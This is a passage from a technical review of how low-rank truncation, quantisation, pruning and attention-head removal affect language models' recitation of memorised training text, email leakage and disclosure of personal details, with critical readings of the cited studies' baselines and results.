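SVD-LLM, which takes account of a matrix's inputs, leaves the model accurate enough to compare its results on different tests. When the share of parameters removed rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64.0% to 47.3%. On WinoGrande, where the model must work out which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, it fell from 65.7% to 55.4%. Guessing would score 25% on ARC-Easy and 50% on WinoGrande, so the model kept 57% of its margin above chance on the first and only 34% on the second. The test that depends more on stored facts held up better.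 After the K-FAC edit, by contrast, OLMo-2 kept 98% of its WinoGrande score.

These tests provide little evidence about arithmetic. LLaMA-7B scored 23.2% on MathQA after SVD-LLM removed 20% of its parameters, but guessing among the five options would score about 20%. GSM8K is more informative because the model has to write out a solution. *GA-SVD* (2026) reports a GSM8K score of 18.5% for Mistral-7B with 20% of the parameters removed, better than any of the SVD methods it was compared with. It argues that compression harms written answers more than multiple-choice ones because the model must stay coherent over a long output. A low GSM8K score may therefore reflect bad arithmetic or an earlier mistake in the solution. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* also finds that the relationship between perplexity and accuracy varies greatly from task to task, so arithmetic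 may get worse even when perplexity rises only slightly.

Milder truncation can leave arithmetic almost intact. After Chen and colleagues applied LASER to Llama 3.1 8B, the model kept 96% of its GSM8K score when given eight worked examples, compared with 66% for OLMo-2 after the K-FAC edit. But they chose the truncation to help with reasoning and did not test whether it suppressed memorised text. Running GSM8K on the truncated OLMo-2 model that recited only 3% of its training passages would show whether arithmetic survives when truncation does suppress memorised text.

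## Training-data leakage from compressed models

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 to suppress recitation, whereas when engineers compress a model to save space, any loss of memorised text is a side effect. That side effect would be useful, because training data often includes private and copyrighted text. Asante and colleagues tested whether low-rank compression stops models from revealing email addresses, and found a large drop in leakage. But it is unclear how well their compressed models still worked, and other kinds of compression also reduce recall.

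### Email addresses from the Enron corpus

The Enron corpus contains more than 600,000 real emails from about 150 users. Asante and colleagues gave each model the text just before an email address in the corpus, then checked what address the model produced. They separately measured how often it got the whole address, the username before the @ sign, and the domain after it right. Their "leakage rate" is the average of these three percentages, so an answer with only the right domain counts a third as much as a complete address.

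The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 200 tokens of preceding text.

| Share of the sum of singular values kept | Leakage rate | Whole address | Username | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (original) | 0.4404% | 0.0651% | 0.5405% | 0.7157% |
| 70% | 0.0033% | 0 | 0 | 0.0100% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fall from 0.4404% to 0.0033% is more than a hundredfold, but the original model gave a complete address for only about one prompt in 1,500. Unlike OLMo-2 on its test passages, it recalled little to begin with. Some of the partial matches may not be memorised, because a model can sometimes guess the username or domain when the preceding text names a person and a company. Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so outsiders can't check which of the emails it includes.

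LLaMA-2 13B had a higher leakage rate before compression. Asante and colleagues compressed it with plain SVD, the Fisher-weighted method FWSVD, and BASEL, their group's own method, which they describe as semantically guided. They list the original model's leakage rate as 3.99%, but this appears to be a labelling error, because elsewhere the paper gives the same figures for a version fine-tuned on mathematics and a rate of 1.91% for the plain model. From 1.91%, SVD at 70% reduced leakage by about 95%, to 0.11%, and SVD at 50% reduced it to 0.02%.

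Keeping 50% of the sum of the singular values shrinks the 13B model to roughly the size of LLaMA-2 7B, but its leakage rate is about a hundredth of the ordinary 7B model's 2.12%. A model of that size can evidently hold this information, so the low rate must come from the truncation disrupting it, not from the smaller number of parameters.

### How well the compressed models still work

Compression could reduce leakage simply by damaging the model, since a model that produces nonsense leaks no training data. In an earlier version of the paper, Asante and colleagues argue that lost ability does not explain the drop, and that low rank limits what the model can represent and disrupts "memorization pathways". As evidence, they give accuracies on three classification tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from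 another.

| Compressed LLaMA-2 13B | Leakage rate | Film reviews | Matching questions | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWSVD, 70% | 0.788% | 90% | 24% | 53% |
| FWSVD, 50% | 0.350% | 63% | 34% | 45% |
| SVD, 70% | 0.105% | 89% | 35% | 33% |
| BASEL, 50% | 0.030% | 82% | 28% | 17% |
| SVD, 50% | 0.020% | 73% | 31% | 2% |
| BASEL, 70% | 0.002% | 78% | 24% | 38% |
| Guessing | – | 50% | 50% | 33% |

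The comparison that supports the paper's argument has the same labelling problem. It lists the original model's accuracy on film reviews as only 52%, which makes most of the compressed models look better. That figure seems to belong to the maths-tuned version, since the text reports 93% for the plain model.

Measured against the right baseline, SVD at 70% kept nearly all of the model's accuracy on film reviews, but its score on inference was no better than guessing. Every compressed model scored below 50% on matching questions, which have only two possible answers. This suggests that the models often failed to give a valid answer. The two FWSVD models leaked the most and also did best on inference, as one would expect if leakage fell partly because the models were damaged.

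For the compressed Qwen models, the paper reports only how much accuracy falls when someone rewords the inputs to mislead the model. On matching questions, the original model lost 63.4 points, the 70% version lost 1.2 and the 50% version lost 0.02. Asante and colleagues interpret the small losses as robustness. But a model that gives the same answer to every question would also lose nothing, so these figures can't show that the compressed models still worked.

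The LLaMA-2 scores are also surprisingly high if the models were only truncated. Plain truncation badly damaged the first LLaMA 13B when it removed only 20% of the parameters. SVD at 50% removes nearly half, yet the compressed LLaMA-2 model still classified 73% of film reviews correctly. The models may have been trained further after truncation, which would itself affect what they recall. Perplexity on ordinary emails, measured on the same models as the leakage, would be a much better check than these scores, as would the number of times each model writes a well-formed address, whether or not it is the right one.

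### Personal details from earlier in a conversation

Asante and colleagues (final version in Findings of the ACL, July 2026) also ran a test in which compression made privacy worse. They put personal details such as phone numbers and social security numbers into a conversation, then asked the model to repeat them. Some prompts also contained example exchanges showing either refusals or disclosures. The table gives the share of requests that LLaMA-2 13B answered with the private detail.

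| Model | No examples | Examples of refusing | Examples of disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 3.3% | 33.5% |
| FWSVD, 70% | 26.3% | 13.3% | 34.3% |
| BASEL, 70% | 42.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |
| SVD, 70% | 47.3% | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| SVD, 50% | 56.6% | 29.2% | 29.5% |

Their explanation is that compressed models respond more readily, even when a response exposes private information. This is consistent with the Enron result because the two tests involve different abilities. The model has to recall an Enron address from training, but it can repeat a phone number from the conversation by copying it from the prompt. Jin and colleagues found that pruned models can still use their prompts long after they start losing facts.

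Compression does not seem to increase disclosure by making the model refuse less often. When the prompt contained examples of refusing, the original model refused 49.3% of the requests and the SVD model at 70% refused 49.0%. The SVD model's additional disclosures came from the remaining requests, where the original usually gave neither a refusal nor the right detail. The original 7B model did this even more often. With no examples in the prompt, it refused only 0.4% of the requests but disclosed nothing.

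These are base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or protect privacy. When they don't disclose a detail, the reason may be only that they continued the text without answering. Truncation could make direct answers more common, much as LASER made Pythia 1B rank "Spain" above "the". That would also explain why compression made little difference when the prompt contained examples of disclosure, since those examples already show the model how to answer.

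The Chat versions of LLaMA-2 show the effect of real training to withhold information. The 7B Chat model refused 77% of the Enron prompts and had a leakage rate of 0.00%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it refused 34% and its leakage rate rose to 0.38%. Mathematics problems would not have taught it the addresses, so the Chat model must already have been able to produce or guess them. A low leakage rate can therefore mean either that a model has lost the information or that it refuses to give it. The compressed LLaMA-2 models almost never refused the Enron prompts, so refusals do not explain their low rates. But Asante and colleagues compressed only base versions of LLaMA-2, so it remains unknown whether truncation would weaken a Chat model's refusals.

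### Other ways to make a model smaller

If models store memorised text in weak singular directions, truncating those directions should suppress recitation with less harm to general abilities than other compression methods cause. Researchers have measured recall after three of those other methods.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its group. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) tested Pythia models of three sizes, each on sequences that a public list gives as memorised by that model. The models saw 32 tokens and had to produce the next 32 exactly. Even at full precision, they did this for only 76–83% of the sequences, a mismatch with the list similar to the one Eichin and colleagues found with earlier lists for Pythia. Sasi therefore measured each quantised model against its own full-precision score.

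Another approach removes attention heads. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* attaches an on-off switch to every head, then trains the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. This training uses no memorised passages. As a control, the paper also removes the same number of heads at random.

Two papers tested pruning individual weights. *Pruning as a Defense* (Gupta, Waghela et al., 2025) removed the smallest weights from Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. It tested recall on 5,000 random training sequences rather than ones known to be memorised, so the unpruned 12B model recited only 2.2% of them. *Controllable Memorization in LLMs via Weight Pruning* (Ni, Wang et al., 2025) compared several ways of choosing 30% of the weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers the size of the inputs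 that each weight multiplies. The paper's own method trains a mask over the weights to keep the loss on ordinary web text low.

The table compares these results with the truncation of OLMo-2. Recall is relative to each model's score before compression.

| What the researchers changed | Model | Change in perplexity | Exact recall kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight (Sasi) | Pythia 1B | +0.3% | 99.5% |
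| 4 bits per weight (Sasi) | Pythia 1B | +4% | 72% |
| 4 bits per weight (Sasi) | Pythia 410M | +73% | 27% |
| 35–45% of weights, smallest in each layer (Gupta and colleagues) | Pythia 12B | +9% | 73% |
| 30% of weights, Wanda (Ni and colleagues) | Pythia 2.8B | +6% | 44% |
| 30% of weights, smallest (Ni and colleagues) | Pythia 2.8B | +35% | 5% |
| 30% of weights, trained mask (Ni and colleagues) | Pythia 2.8B | +15% | 0.6% |
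| 37% of heads, chosen by search (*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*) | Pythia 6.9B | −2% | 17.5% |
| 37% of heads, at random (*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*) | Pythia 6.9B | +149% | 24% |
| SVD truncation in one layer (Merullo and colleagues) | OLMo-2 7B | +18% | 3% |

These studies used different models, passages and test texts, so small differences between their results mean little. But truncation shows no clear advantage over the other methods. The trained mask removed nearly all exact recall with a similar rise in perplexity, and like truncation it needed no examples of memorised text.

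The head search had the most favourable result, cutting recall by more than four fifths while slightly lowering perplexity. However, the researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, the same kind of text they had used to choose the heads. When they chose heads with LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, they reported performance only on LAMBADA. Neither test measures whether the pruned model can still answer factual questions or do arithmetic, the abilities that declined most when Merullo and colleagues suppressed recall with the K-FAC edit.

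The attention results also agree with earlier signs that attention matters for recitation. When Gupta and colleagues pruned only the attention layers of Pythia 12B, the share of sequences it recited fell from 2.2% to 0.8%, but perplexity rose by 45%. Pruning only the last quarter of the layers reduced the share to 1.0% and raised perplexity by 12%. These figures are rough. The unpruned 410M model recites about 1.5% of the sequences in one set of results and 0.5% in another, although it should be the same model in both.

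### Does recall fall faster than general ability?

Sasi measures this with a "selectivity" score,

$$s = \frac{\ln m}{\ln c},$$

where $m$ is the share of exact recall that remains and $c$ is the original perplexity divided by the new one. A score above 1 means that recall fell faster. Pythia 1B at four bits has $m = 0.72$ and $c = 0.96$, which gives a score of 8. Sasi found scores above 1 for every quantised model, and every row in the table above where perplexity rose would also score above 1.

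Exact recall requires every token to be correct, so an independent error rate of 1% per token would lower it to 72% over 32 tokens. A high selectivity score may therefore reflect the number of tokens tested as much as any special fragility of memorised text.

Ni and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by reporting the average loss per token on both memorised sequences and ordinary Wikipedia text. Wanda pruning of Pythia 2.8B raised the loss by 0.16 on the memorised sequences and 0.06 on Wikipedia. Magnitude pruning raised it by 0.97 and 0.30 respectively. The loss per token therefore rose about three times as much on memorised text, so the scoring method does not fully explain the difference.

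The larger rise in loss on memorised text has two possible explanations. The weights that support memorised text may be easier to damage, or the damage may make all predictions less confident, which raises the loss most where the model was most confident before. A higher loss also doesn't always mean less recitation. When Ni and colleagues trained the mask to increase recall, exact recall in Pythia 2.8B rose slightly, from 49.4% to 51.0%, even though the loss on the memorised sequences rose by 0.80.

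That experiment also shows that removing weights does not always reduce memorisation, because the effect depends on which weights the researchers remove as well as how many. In the smaller Pythia 410M, removing 30% of the weights with a mask trained for recall raised recall from 22.7% to 39.2% on sequences that the researchers had not used to train the mask.

### Whether weak directions are special

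Several kinds of compression suppress recitation. Weak singular directions may still have a special role in it, because some of these methods damage those directions too. Rounding errors from quantisation behave roughly like random noise, which affects all directions by a similar amount and so changes weak ones proportionally more. An error of 0.1 is 1% of a singular value of 10 but half of a singular value of 0.2. Yunis and colleagues found that pruning the smallest weights also tends to preserve the strongest singular directions. If recall depended on weak directions, both methods should reduce it.

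Removing an attention head, by contrast, deletes everything the head contributes, through both strong and weak directions. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reports that this suppressed recitation about as well with heads chosen at random as with heads chosen by search. Pythia 6.9B recited 3,500 of 20,000 sequences after removal guided by search and 4,751 after random removal. The choice of heads had a much larger effect on perplexity, which was 6.73 with search and 17.20 with random selection.

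If weak directions play a special role in memorisation, truncating them should reduce recall more than quantisation, pruning or head removal does, when each edit is made to the same model and causes the same loss of general ability. None of these studies makes that comparison.

### Larger models may keep more

Sasi expects training data to remain extractable from large models after quantisation, but acknowledges that this is an extrapolation. At four bits, Pythia 1B kept 72% of its exact recall, while the 160M model kept 39% and the 410M model kept 27%. Three sizes do not establish a trend, especially since the middle one kept the least. The models that lost more recall also suffered more general damage, as perplexity rose by 4% in the 1B model, 41% in the 160M model and 73% in the 410M model.

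The pruning results of Gupta and colleagues cover a wider range and point the same way. After they removed the smallest weights in every layer, the models kept the following shares of their original recall:

| Pythia model | Weights removed | Recall kept |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 10–15% | 25% |
| 410M | 15–20% | 38% |
| 2.8B | 20–30% | 46% |
| 6.9B | 30–40% | 67% |
| 12B | 35–45% | 73% |

The larger models could still recite more sequences even though they lost a larger share of their weights. With only 5,000 sequences tested, the 160M model's figure reflects a drop from about 33 recited sequences to 8, but the trend is consistent across all five sizes.

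The same could happen with low-rank compression. Plain truncation damages larger LLaMA models much less than smaller ones, and calibration data reduces the damage further. If recall fails mainly because truncation disrupts the whole model, better compression methods will preserve more recall. The near-zero leakage that Asante and colleagues measured might then not carry over to a large, well-compressed model.

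### What an attacker could still recover

A model that no longer reproduces a passage exactly may still reveal much of it. In Sasi's tests, Pythia 410M at four bits reproduced 23% of the sequences in full. Across all sequences, it got about the first 12 of the 32 tokens right on average, and about the first 6 in those it failed to complete. Ni and colleagues also counted matching tokens anywhere in the continuation, and found that Pythia 2.8B, after Wanda pruning, reproduced 21.5% of the sequences exactly but matched 48.3% of the tokens. A model can predict some of these tokens from ordinary knowledge of language, but a partial match can be enough to expose a name or most of a phone number.

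Internal measurements also suggest that pruning weakens memories without erasing them. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reports the gap between the scores of a model's two most likely next tokens, which shows how strongly the model favours the top one. In Pythia 2.8B, removing heads reduced the average gap from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised sequences and from 2.01 to 1.86 on others. After pruning, the gap was still about twice as large on memorised text. The researchers warn that sampling, longer prompts or a deliberate attack might recover text that greedy decoding does not. Their method also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can switch the heads back on.

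In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, without extracting any text from the model. This could reveal, for example, that someone was a patient in a medical study. Shang, Wang and colleagues report in *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* that pruning a network in repeated rounds significantly increases memorisation and makes such attacks easier. Iterative pruning usually includes retraining between rounds, so repeated exposure to the same data may be the cause.

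Sasi argues that membership inference is the wrong test for the risk of a model reproducing its training data, and cites several studies in which quantisation made membership inference harder. A model that resists membership inference may still recite a document. Membership inference still matters for privacy, though, because a model that recites nothing may reveal whose data it trained on. Supporting a claim that compression protects privacy would therefore require testing for both recitation and membership inference.

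Compression can undo attempts to remove information from a model. Sasi cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which quantising a model brought back knowledge that researchers had trained it to forget. One plausible reason is that this training had changed the weights only slightly, and rounding them to a few values cancelled many of the changes. A developer who removes private text from a model and then compresses it would therefore need to repeat the extraction tests on the compressed version.
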